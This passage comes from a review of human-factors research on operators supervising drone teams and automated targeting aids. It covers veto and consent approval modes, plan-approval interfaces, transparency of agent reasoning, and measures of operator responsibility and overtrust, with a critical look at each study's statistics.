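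The highlighting led operators to try to remove every conflict from four schedules at once instead of dealing with the next few events. Many of those conflicts were far enough ahead that they might never occur, but the display gave distant and near ones the same emphasis. Each of the software's suggestions removed one conflict but could create another later, and the operator had to work that out unaided. Manual operators, who had only a table, dealt with problems as they came up and scored about as well as passive operators.

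The timeline may also have distracted people. Mitchell and colleagues saw passive and active operators stare at it while their drones flew into threat zones clearly visible on the map. Manual operators kept looking back and forth because they had to compare the table with a clock on the map screen.

In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee tested a redesign with 15 new participants. They replaced the strong highlighting with a dashed outline and gave some participants a small diagram that previewed the effects of a delay before they requested it. The diagram covered either the drone concerned or all four. Participants with the one-drone preview scored significantly better than the rest (p = 0.004), while those with the four-drone preview did no better than people who had only the timeline. The four-drone group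 also switched proposed delays on and off about twice as often, apparently because they had trouble interpreting the diagrams.

The best performers requested few delays and focused on drones that would arrive late. A late arrival guarantees a missed target, while two drones needing attention at once only makes a miss more likely. The first display had emphasized these overlaps, the less serious problem. An operator who follows such advice makes the decision, but the designer has already influenced which decisions the operator considers.

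### Three people at each level

The experiment is more useful for showing how errors arise than for ranking the levels. Each participant worked at only one level, so one unusually good or distracted person could noticeably shift a group's average. The analysis also overstates the evidence for a difference between levels. With 12 people in four groups, and age as a further factor, seven degrees of freedom remain for comparing the groups' averages. The test of overall score used 10.8, in effect counting each person's two sessions as extra data. With seven, the same test statistic would give a p value of about 0.10 instead of 0.076.

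The lack of a significant difference in wrong strikes (p = 0.878) is almost no evidence that the levels were equally safe. Suppose operators at one level wrongly struck one withdrawn target in nine, and those at another struck two in nine. Researchers would need about 170 withdrawn targets per level, or nearly 60 people with three each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The way some measures were defined also gave the veto level an advantage. Observers rated each operator's situation awareness partly by how long drones lingered at missed or withdrawn targets. Automatic firing prevents many missed targets, so it would raise that rating even if the operator understood no more. The veto group's high rating for understanding the current situation is therefore weak evidence that its members were more aware. They took about as long as manual operators to answer the commanders'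 questions, which suggests that automating the firing had not freed much of their attention.

Waiting times have a related problem, because part of their correlation with the overall score comes from counting the same failure twice. Failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of the waiting in quiet sessions and 72% in busy ones, and this kind of waiting correlated strongly and negatively with the score (r = −0.894). Each missed target, however, both added 30 seconds to the recorded waiting time and lost the operator points.

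The simulation ran about four times faster than a real strike, which made checks harder to fit in, but its tasks were simpler than real ones, so its speed could have affected the result in either direction. Mitchell and colleagues did not consider their participants experts, and expected further training to reduce the waiting caused by poor awareness.

### What the later papers concluded

In the first report, Mitchell and colleagues had reservations about every level but judged that the passive timeline probably offered the best balance. Its operators scored reasonably well, had fairly low workload and tied for the fewest wrong strikes. The researchers also suggested keeping automatic firing for routine targets and using a lower level of autonomy for critical events. A new order about a target could then switch its strike from veto to consent.

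Cummings and Mitchell saw evidence of automation bias in the veto group, because its operators seemed content to let the software fire without comparing the target with the latest orders. They doubted that a veto is acceptable for weapon release, despite the better overall performance, but thought it might suit reconnaissance. Their recommendation is reasonable given how much harm a wrong strike can do, but the counts do not establish that automation bias caused the veto group's errors. Manual operators, who had no automatic firing to rely on, destroyed even more withdrawn targets. The 2005 report attributed their errors to high workload and a habitual pattern of scanning the screens, and high workload could explain some of the veto group's errors too.

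The paper also differs from the report on two points. It says active operators scored significantly lower than all three other groups in the busy sessions, but the report's detailed comparison found a significant gap only with the veto group. Cummings and colleagues later compared just the passive and active levels and found a difference (p = 0.027), but they chose those two of the four levels after seeing the results, which makes that figure less persuasive. The paper also attributes the findings on situation awareness to participants' answers in the chat window. The report gave the same p values for the observers' ratings, after dropping the chat answers because the two measures disagreed.

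Consent would not necessarily have solved the problem. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a project by Dunlap in which operators accepted or rejected attack plans proposed by four, six or eight armed drones. Because the plans were usually right, the operators came to accept them automatically, and more strikes hit non-targets at higher levels of automation.

The review also reports an estimate that the best number of armed drones for one person to manage on a mission of this kind is between two and four, and that performance would drop significantly beyond about five. The estimate came from a model that minimized the cost of the mission. The costs the review lists are operating expenses such as fuel, missed targets and delays, and do not include wrong strikes. A team of two to four drones could therefore still be too large for its operator to catch a withdrawn target in time.

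## Approving plans for a whole drone team

Planning software can cut the number of approvals an operator must give by allocating tasks across the whole team and submitting the result as one plan. This is still consent mode, but a single click covers many choices that the operator has not inspected. In experiments with one such planner, the best operators improved the team's search by adding their own goals. There is much less evidence that people notice a planner's mistakes, and airline pilots in a similar position often missed them.

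### One approval for many choices

Four drones can divide ten tasks among themselves in about a million ways (4^10), not counting the order of the tasks. No operator can compare them all, so a planner is useful. But the operator may not have time to check every part of the plan it proposes.

Suppose the planner gets each of the ten allocations right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, all ten are right in 0.98^10, or 82%, of plans, so almost one plan in five contains a mistake. If a plan has one wrong allocation, an operator who looks at three before approving has a 30% chance of opening it. If they spot 80% of the errors they open, they catch it 24% of the time. In the review-rate formula for single labels, consent fixed r, the share of items the operator opens, at 1, but here r is 0.3. The log records an approval even though the operator checked only some of the allocations,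 as often happens under veto.

An operator who rejects the plan because of one bad allocation also loses the nine good ones, at least until the planner produces another plan. If the operator does nothing, the drones carry on with the old plan, which may be out of date.

### A planner that lets the drones bid

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) studied plan approval with the OPS-USERS system. One operator supervised a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The team had to search for and track moving targets, and destroy the hostile ones.

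The planner is decentralized, with each vehicle running its own copy. Each vehicle calculates how much a task would add to the value of its schedule and bids that amount. If a search task would raise the value of the armed drone's schedule from 20 points to 23 and the boat's from 12 to 18, the boat wins the task with a bid of six against the drone's three. The vehicles exchange bids until no two claim the same task. Planning takes less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks.

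Another copy of the planner, at the ground station, draws up the list of tasks for the operator to approve. The operator settles what the team will do, and the vehicles settle most of how they do it:

| Choice | Who makes it | Operator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the plan includes | Planner proposes, operator can change | Required |
| Which vehicle does each task | Vehicles, by bidding | None |
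| Routes | Vehicles | None |
| When to refuel | Vehicles | None |
| Whether a target is hostile | Operator | The operator's own decision |
| Whether to fire | Operator | Required for every launch |

After the operator approves a plan, the vehicles can still swap tasks without further approval. They can also carry out the plan if the radio link fails, so the approval has no obvious end. The team will continue a search approved ten minutes ago even if the information behind it has since changed. The armed drone, however, shadows a hostile target and waits for the order to fire, and it keeps waiting if the link fails.

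The operator reviews plans on a screen that shows one shape each for the current plan, the planner's proposal and a working version the operator can edit. The upper part of each shape fills with color according to how much area the team would search, and the lower part according to the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan includes. The fullest shape represents the best plan. To test a change, the operator drags a task into an area marked "assign", and the planner tries to fit it in. If it can't, the task pops back out.

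This lets an operator compare plans in seconds, but the shapes show only totals, not which drone will stop watching which target. They also depend on the designer's idea of a good plan. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that such planners typically consider only the variables that designers identified at the start, and give them fixed weights.

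The weights can determine whether a new plan scores higher than the current one. OPS-USERS alerted the operator when a new plan scored at least 10% higher. Suppose a designer gives two points for each target tracked and one for each sector searched. The current plan tracks two targets and searches 14 sectors, for 18 points. A new plan tracks four and searches 12, for 20 points. That is 11% higher, so the button turns green to alert the operator. If the commander values a sector as much as a target, both plans are worth 16. An operator who approves the new plan because of its higher score has adopted the designer's priorities, perhaps without knowing what they are.

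### Where the gain of up to 50% came from

In an experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues, 31 people each did three ten-minute missions after about half an hour of training. During the missions, a light and a sound announced a better plan about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The researchers asked participants to evaluate each plan when the prompt came, but only nine did so. The researchers called these nine "consenters" because they kept to the planner's schedule, even though they changed about 30% of its plans.

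The main comparison was between these nine, who performed significantly better than the other 22, and a single operator who played a perfectly obedient person in 27 further missions. This operator, who usually reacted within half a second, opened every new plan when prompted, approved it unchanged and never created a search task.

| Measure | The nine compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
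| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more (p < 0.001) |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Time for which the team kept track of targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference (p = 0.974) |

The 50% gain is therefore the largest on one measure, and it comes from the most cooperative third of the participants. If the other 22 had only matched the obedient operator, the average gain across all 31 would have been about 15%. The comparison left those 22 out, so they may have done better or worse than the obedient operator.

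The gain may have come from the operator's view of the whole map. Planning time grows exponentially with the length of a search path, so each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead. A person could see a distant unsearched area and create a task there. Tracking, by contrast, required fast, precise calculation, and the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time.

However, the nine participants edited plans and created search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither. The new tasks alone could account for all the extra targets. The researchers also put no deliberate mistakes in the plans. The experiment is good evidence that people can add useful goals to a planner's work, but it did not measure how often their approval stops a bad plan.

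The obedient operator's team also searched more area when prompts came less often. Cummings, How and colleagues think this is because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approval, and the vehicles searched in the meantime. Slow approval can therefore change what the team does, even when the operator eventually accepts everything.

### How often the planner asks

The planner could produce a slightly better plan about every ten seconds, so someone had to decide how many to show the operator. At one prompt every 30 seconds, the operator gets 20 plans in a ten-minute mission. The nine consenters were busy 44% of the time on average, not counting monitoring. That is about 13 seconds of active work per 30-second cycle, or 1.3 seconds for each task in a ten-task plan. They also had to identify targets, answer messages and approve launches in those 13 seconds. A 120-second cycle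 would allow 5.3 seconds per task.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had already analyzed how participants differed and concluded that rapid replanning can cause high workload and so worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and got worse performance from the vehicles. People with video game experience tended to work with the planner more, while those with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft did worse.

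None of the nine consenters had military experience, and the participants who did tended to view unmanned vehicles negatively, so soldiers may not use such a planner as its designers intended. But participants chose for themselves whether to follow the prompts. Those who did may have been better at the task to begin with, so the difference does not prove that keeping to the schedule improved performance. About 35% of participants said that the planner frustrated them, and some of them may have had good reasons to ignore it.

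*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) was a follow-up in which 29 operators could set the interval between prompts themselves. They used a dial that ranged from one second to six minutes, and they could also turn the prompts off. All of them had used the simulation before. Each did three 15-minute missions, which began with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

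| Starting interval | Median of operators' average intervals | Operators who never changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30.0 s | 12 of 29 |
| 45 s | 45.0 s | 13 of 29 |
| 120 s | 92.8 s | 8 of 29 |

Operators used the dial in 62% of missions but tended to stay near the starting value (p < 0.001). Missions that started with more frequent prompts had significantly lower performance. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* instead describes operators as favoring particular intervals wherever the dial started. The medians above better fit the finding that operators stayed near the starting value. The same paper reports that more replanning led the team to destroy more targets but track them less well, so the best interval depends on the mission.

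Many operators did not adjust the dial, so its starting value determined how long they had to look at each plan. Designers choose that value, as they do the workload threshold in the Dutch naval system, and their choice affects how much the operator checks.

### The conflicts that pilots approved

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether consent stops mistakes by presenting pilots with mistakes and counting how many got through. The 30 pilots flew the Boeing 757, an airliner whose flight computer can carry out an entire descent. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, known as clearances. Every descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot could prevent by refusing what the machine proposed to do or by intervening.

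Olson and Sarter (1999) describe two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is faulty. It may break a rule or another constraint on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected or undesirable way.

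The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when they had little time, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter trace this to the flight computer's poor feedback about what it was doing and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot who expects a particular action can look for it and notice if it is missing. An extra action is harder to catch because nothing prompts the pilot to look for it, and the display may not make it stand out.

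*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes a crash in which a sound goal led to a disastrous action. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a three-degree descent loses about 740 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended more than four times as fast as the crew intended and crashed short of the runway. The error lay in how the autopilot interpreted the entry, so rechecking the goal would not have helped.

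A drone operator can easily face the same kind of conflict. When an operator creates a search task in OPS-USERS, the vehicles must rearrange their schedules to fit it in. Suppose the operator wants a drone to search a valley and approves a new plan that includes the search. To make room for it, the vehicles have postponed their next look at a hostile truck, and the truck drives away. The operator knowingly approved the search but had no reason to look for this side effect.

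*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind the pilot study, also reported that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were both associated with poorer detection. The first result makes sense, since a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. A drone operator might likewise accept a commander's order without checking whether it still fits the situation. The second result is more surprising. One guess is that pilots who distrust the automation may use it less and so know less about how it normally behaves.

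These results are stronger evidence than most of the student experiments because the participants were airline pilots doing a familiar job. They even had an advantage, since every descent contained a conflict and frequent errors keep people checking. But a pilot in descent monitors one aircraft with instruments designed for that purpose, while the supervisor of a drone team has to predict the behavior of several vehicles whose division of labor can change after the approval.

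### Whether reasons help

If operators miss conflicts because they can't predict what an agent will do, explaining its plans should help. The US Army Research Laboratory and its partners tested this idea using a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. Its three levels, which correspond to the three levels of situation awareness, cover what the agent is doing or proposing, its reasons, and the outcome it predicts, including how uncertain the prediction is. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) applied the model to an agent that helps one person manage several kinds of unmanned vehicles in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*.

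The third level has brought mixed results. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty to the display did not raise trust further. It also found evidence that greater transparency need not increase workload. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, including uncertainty in the display appeared to lower usability, but performance rose. People may dislike information that helps them, so a designer shouldn't rely on ratings alone.

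Experiments of this kind need to report separately how often people accept good plans and how often they reject bad ones. Suppose 80 of 100 plans are good, and an operator accepts 85% of the good ones and rejects half of the bad ones. The operator makes 68 + 10 = 78 correct decisions. If an explanation only makes the operator more inclined to accept plans, they might accept 95% of the good ones and reject 40% of the bad ones. They would then make 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions, but accept 12 bad plans instead of 10. If a bad plan can kill people, the explanation may have made the team more dangerous.

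In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues counted both kinds of error. Their participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes suggested a different route, and some of its suggestions were wrong. Each participant had one of three levels of access to the agent's reasoning.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the suggested one. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, meaning less ready to accept a wrong suggestion. At the highest level of access, however, the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous. Participants then became complacent again and performed worse than they had with less explanation, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

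In the second experiment, different participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on their complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. One interpretation is that reasons are most useful when the operator has nothing else to judge by, since someone who can see hazards on both routes can compare them directly. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about the task may offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation.

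Explanations from several drones at once create a further problem. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed recordings of search missions with four simulated drones to 78 crowd workers and seven people with drone experience. The drones changed their behavior without requesting approval, and the screen displayed the reason. In one recording, a drone slowed down and flew lower because it had detected mist. Some of the reasons were wrong, as when a drone began tracking an object it had mistaken for a person.

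When two events happened at once, 64% of crowd workers understood both with short explanations, but only 48% did with detailed ones. Each crowd worker watched one of five recordings, and each recording had about 16 viewers on average, so this gap probably amounts to two or three people. The comments still support the finding. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and one experienced participant "only had time to read the event details for the purple drone".

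The participants were also too ready to believe what they read. In the recording with the imaginary person, crowd workers answered 23% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% in a recording where a single drone was right. Five of the seven experienced participants believed the person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody watched the same mistake without an explanation. The object may have been hard to identify in the video, which was the most common complaint about that recording.

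The designers' advice is still sensible. Participants could correctly report about four details, however many events occurred, so the designers recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information. A short label beside each drone's icon should pair the event with the response, as in "mist detected, flying lower". Explanations should cover the most uncertain or potentially most harmful actions first, and include the video frames behind each decision so that the operator can check it.

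To prevent overload, their interface left out the detailed explanation when a drone was very confident, but this also hides the evidence behind reports that are confident but wrong. In the recording with short explanations, one of the two confident reports was wrong. Evidence is even more important with planners built on language models, because they can write a fluent justification for a bad plan as easily as for a good one.

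### When the agent can refuse

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues) describes a flight simulator study at Georgia Tech that included an agent that could refuse the operator's requests, whereas plan approval usually assumes that the operator has the last word. The 27 participants, nearly all with little or no flying experience, sat in the mock cabin of a single aircraft flown by an AI pilot. They had to classify the ships in an area quickly while staying out of range of enemy weapons. Each person completed eight missions, with four kinds of AI pilot and either ten slow ships or 20 faster ones.

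| AI pilot | What happened to the participant's input |
|---|---|
| Waypoint | The aircraft flew to any point the participant clicked |
| Collaborative | The AI pilot accepted or refused the request, without explaining a refusal |
| Collision avoidance | The aircraft flew to the point but steered around armed ships |
| Search optimization | On request, the AI pilot suggested a new search pattern, which the participant could accept, reject or have recalculated |

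The last of these is consent mode, in which participants had the highest situation awareness during busy missions. From this, Agbeyibor and colleagues infer that operators should take part in decisions when the pace increases. This is plausible but weakly supported. They measured awareness with one pass-or-fail question per mission. The significant difference they report for busy missions (p = 0.014) is between the waypoint pilot and collision avoidance, where the software did more of the work without asking. In quiet missions, participants were most aware with the pilot that could refuse them.

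Participants found the refusals more frustrating than anything the other AI pilots did. In interviews afterwards, they mainly blamed the lack of any explanation. Agbeyibor and colleagues present this as support for their prediction that sharing authority without transparency would also lower awareness and perceived performance. But in their own data, participants on average rated their performance highest with this pilot. They also clicked the most waypoints with it, perhaps because they repeated requests it had refused.

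A refusal by the software matters for responsibility even if it does not make the operator less aware, because the software then determines what happens next, as it did when the Dutch naval system overruled its users. To respond, the operator also needs to know why the software refused. In OPS-USERS, the software could refuse a task because of fuel, time or a conflict with more important tasks. Dropping another task might resolve a conflict of priorities, but it may not help a drone that is low on fuel.

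*Human AI Collaboration*, a presentation by Agbeyibor, adds that participants without AI experience tended to trust the AI pilot too much, while those with it were very skeptical. In a related study of medical evacuation flights, nine emergency medical technicians and a doctor completed their missions with an AI pilot, but they too asked to see its decisions more clearly. The same display may therefore need to make some operators more cautious and help others accept sound advice.

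### What an approver has to see

To decide on a plan for a drone team, an operator needs to see what it would change for each vehicle, including what that vehicle would stop doing. For example, "Drone 2 leaves the hostile truck for four minutes to search the valley" describes the kind of side effect that pilots missed, and lets the operator decide whether the search is worth it. The operator would learn little about the risk from "Search coverage up 11%".

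The operator also needs evidence from outside the planner's summary, such as a recent picture of the truck and the time someone identified it as hostile. Without this, they can judge whether the plan follows from the planner's information but not whether that information is right. They also need to know what the score counts, because a planner will not protect anything its designer left out of the score.

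Showing all of this for every task would overload the operator. It is better to divide the plan by how much harm a mistake could do. The operator could approve ordinary search tasks together and look separately at any change that leaves a hostile target unwatched or sends a drone into danger. OPS-USERS already has the operator review weapon launches separately. The operator must also be able to reject one change without losing the rest of the plan, and have enough time to do so before the next prompt.

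The approval should also have limits. If drones can swap tasks afterwards, the operator should know which swaps the approval covers and which need a new approval. Otherwise, an operator might approve a plan because an unarmed drone will watch a crowded road, and the armed drone might take over that task a minute later. Setting a time when the approval expires would help if the radio link fails, provided the drones have a safe action to fall back on.

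Designers can test whether such a display works by using Olson and Sarter's method of planting bad allocations in otherwise good plans. The test needs to be large, because even if operators caught all of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The planted errors would also have to be as rare as real ones.

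## Measuring the operator's share of a decision

A log of approvals doesn't show how much the operator determined the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate this, expressing the operator's causal responsibility as a number from 0 to 1. The paper demonstrates the measure on a weapon that detects and classifies targets by itself but leaves the final choice about each engagement to the operator.

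### How the calculation works

The measure relies on entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about something. If the possible actions have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0. If Y is the agent's classification and X is the operator's final action, the operator's share is

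Share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the agent's output is known. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about both together minus the uncertainty about the agent's output alone. The operator's share is 0 if an observer could predict every action from the agent's output, and 1 if that output doesn't help predict the action at all.

Suppose an agent recommends striking 50 of 100 objects and sparing the other 50, and the operator reverses five recommendations of each kind. The operator still strikes 50 objects, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that the operator followed it and a 10% chance that they did not. The remaining uncertainty is

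0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47

which makes the operator's share about 0.47. If the operator reversed only 2% of the recommendations, the share would be about 0.14.

The operator's share of responsibility measures how unpredictable their actions are to someone who knows only what the agent recommended, not the percentage of decisions they changed. An operator who changes one decision in ten has almost half of the responsibility, because a few departures add a lot of uncertainty when any of the 100 decisions might be one of them. The share reaches 1 when the operator changes half of the decisions, then falls again. An operator who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends has a share of 0, since the agent's output predicts their every action.

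### Clicks and coin tosses

An operator in consent mode who approves all 100 recommendations has a share of 0, and so does an operator in veto mode who lets all 100 through. The approvals don't raise the share because the decisions can already be predicted from the agent's output. Douer and Meyer conclude that control "in the loop" and "on the loop" can give the operator the same share, since the two may differ only in whether the operator has to act or can stay passive.

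They add that this ignores time, which can matter a lot. Suppose the operator agrees with all 50 recommended strikes but has time to handle only 40. Under veto, all 50 go ahead and the operator's share is 0. Under consent, ten strikes lapse and the share rises to about 0.37, even though the operator never disagreed with the agent. The formula attributes to the operator everything that the agent's output does not predict, including the effects of a long queue.

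The measure also counts random disagreement as part of the operator's share. If the agent is wrong about five objects of each kind, an operator who reverses exactly those ten recommendations gets all 100 decisions right. An operator who instead reverses the recommendations for five objects of each kind at random will on average reverse nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, leaving 82 correct decisions. Both operators have a share of 0.47. An operator who studies every picture and rightly agrees every time has a share of 0, the same as one who accepts every recommendation without looking.

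The measure therefore captures influence and does not measure care or skill. It is still useful to a designer, because a share close to 0 over thousands of decisions is a warning that the approval step changes almost nothing. The designer would then need a test with planted errors to find out whether the operators are careless or the agent makes few mistakes.

### What a rational operator's share would be

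Douer and Meyer also calculated the share that a perfectly rational operator would have. They describe the operator and the agent by their sensitivity, d′, which measures how well each can tell targets from other objects. It is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, an observer with a d′ of 1 is correct about 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2.3 is correct about 87% of the time.

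Under these assumptions, the operator's share of a decision rises with their own sensitivity. It falls as the agent's sensitivity increases, whichever mode the team uses. When the agent is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to 0. When both are equally good, the operator's share is about 40% to 60%. When both are equally poor, it is 60% to 80%, because a poor agent offers little worth following.

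An exception occurs when the designer and the operator want different things. A designer may have set the agent to report anything that could be a target, while the operator cares more about avoiding wrong strikes. A rational operator would then discount the agent's reports, even if the agent is better at identifying targets. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the agent is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share is below 10% when their thresholds are similar, but rises to 40–50% when the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

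These results assume that the operator and the agent have independent evidence, for instance when one uses an optical image and the other an electromagnetic signature. Drone operators often have only the picture that the agent selected, so they have less to contribute than calculated. The model also assumes that the operator knows how good the agent is and that both perform consistently over time, but neither assumption is safe on a long watch.

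### Predicted, measured and felt shares

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that compared real people with the rational operator in a setting that resembled advice mode. Students from Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of the items were defective. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be longer. A red or green square showed the system's classification. The student then clicked to accept or reject the item and immediately learned whether the choice was correct. (The H(X) subtracted in the numerator of the paper's first equation is a misprint for H(Y).)

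The first experiment had 60 students. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (d′ = 1) and half saw easier ones (d′ = 2.3). Each student did 100 trials with a weak system (d′ = 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ = 2.3). In the second experiment, 30 students with the hard rectangles used two strong systems. One had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other was set to miss almost nothing, so it flagged 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the good ones.

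| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, flags too much | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

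The predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, so the model ranks the conditions well, but a correlation doesn't measure how far the predictions are from the measured values. The model was furthest off for students who could barely tell the rectangles apart and worked with a system that was much better at it. Their measured share was nearly four times the predicted share.

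Their larger share made the results worse. Together with the strong system, these students reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. With a neutral threshold, those sensitivities correspond to being right about 84% and 87% of the time. The students would have been right more often if they had always followed the red and green squares. A commander who wants operators to have a "meaningful" share of decisions therefore has to check whether they have information that the agent lacks, since otherwise a larger share may mean more errors.

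The last column averages students' answers to three questions about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have managed without it. The answers followed the measured shares closely (r = 0.94), so students had a fairly good idea of their contribution. But their impression of the system's quality influenced these answers more than their measured contribution did. An agent that merely looks competent could therefore make operators feel they contribute less than they do.

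Students also rated whether a person aided by such a system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, those with the hard task and the strong system gave this an average of 4.3, against 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of answers and concluded that students judged other people much as they judged themselves. The original answers differed, though, perhaps because the students thought that someone can contribute little and still be responsible, but the questions also differed in wording and in whom they concerned.

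### Giving up a correct first judgment

The Tel Aviv students, who were told the right answer after every trial, trusted a good system too little. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants who were never told the right answer trusted a useless adviser too much.

Participants played a drone operator visiting 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then returned without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its own opinion, after which the participant judged the photograph again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and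 the robot warned that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half of the time.

| | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgments reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Judgments reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct final judgments after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
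| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The reversal rates combine correct and wrong first judgments. Holbrook and colleagues do not give a separate rate for correct ones, but it can be estimated by assuming that first judgments were as accurate in these trials as in the others. On that assumption, laboratory participants would have given up about 53% of their correct judgments and 72% of their wrong ones. Out of 100 disagreements, they would have kept 34 of 72 correct judgments and corrected 20 of 28 wrong ones, which gives the 54% accuracy in the table.

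The same calculation for the online study suggests that people gave up about 70% of their correct judgments and 62% of their wrong ones. That conflicts with the researchers' statistical model, in which people in both studies were more willing to give up wrong judgments. The published averages for the online study are therefore slightly inconsistent, which makes its estimate less reliable. Still, people in both studies seem to have given up at least half of the correct answers that the robot disputed.

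By Douer and Meyer's measure, participants still had a large share of the decision. Their final judgment matched the robot's opinion in about 79% of trials in the laboratory and 83% online, which gives shares of roughly 0.75 and 0.67 if enemies and allies were equally common. Their share should have been 1, because the robot's opinion was random and contained no information, but they let it determine a quarter to a third of the decision.

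Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it clearly was, though it is less clear that participants were being unreasonable. Laboratory participants who reversed their judgment had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser who is probably better, and online participants rated the robot's ability at the task higher than their own (3.8 against 2.9 out of five). They also had little chance of finding out that the robot's advice was random. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical laboratory participant about eight times in 12, compared with six for the random one, and few people would notice that difference.

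When the robot agreed, participants who kept their judgment became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An operator who reports being very sure of a target may be sure only because an agent gave the same answer.

The experiment shows that having operators enter the decision themselves in advice mode is weak protection when they have nothing left to check. Participants committed to an answer before hearing the advice, which is a stronger safeguard than in the 2022 reconnaissance experiment, where the suggestion appeared as soon as the operator opened an event. But the photograph came back without its symbol, so participants could compare the robot's opinion only with their memory. In the reconnaissance experiment, the picture stayed on the screen, and advice mode apparently let the fewest mislabels through. Designers who use advice mode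 should therefore make sure that operators can look at the evidence again when they disagree with the agent.

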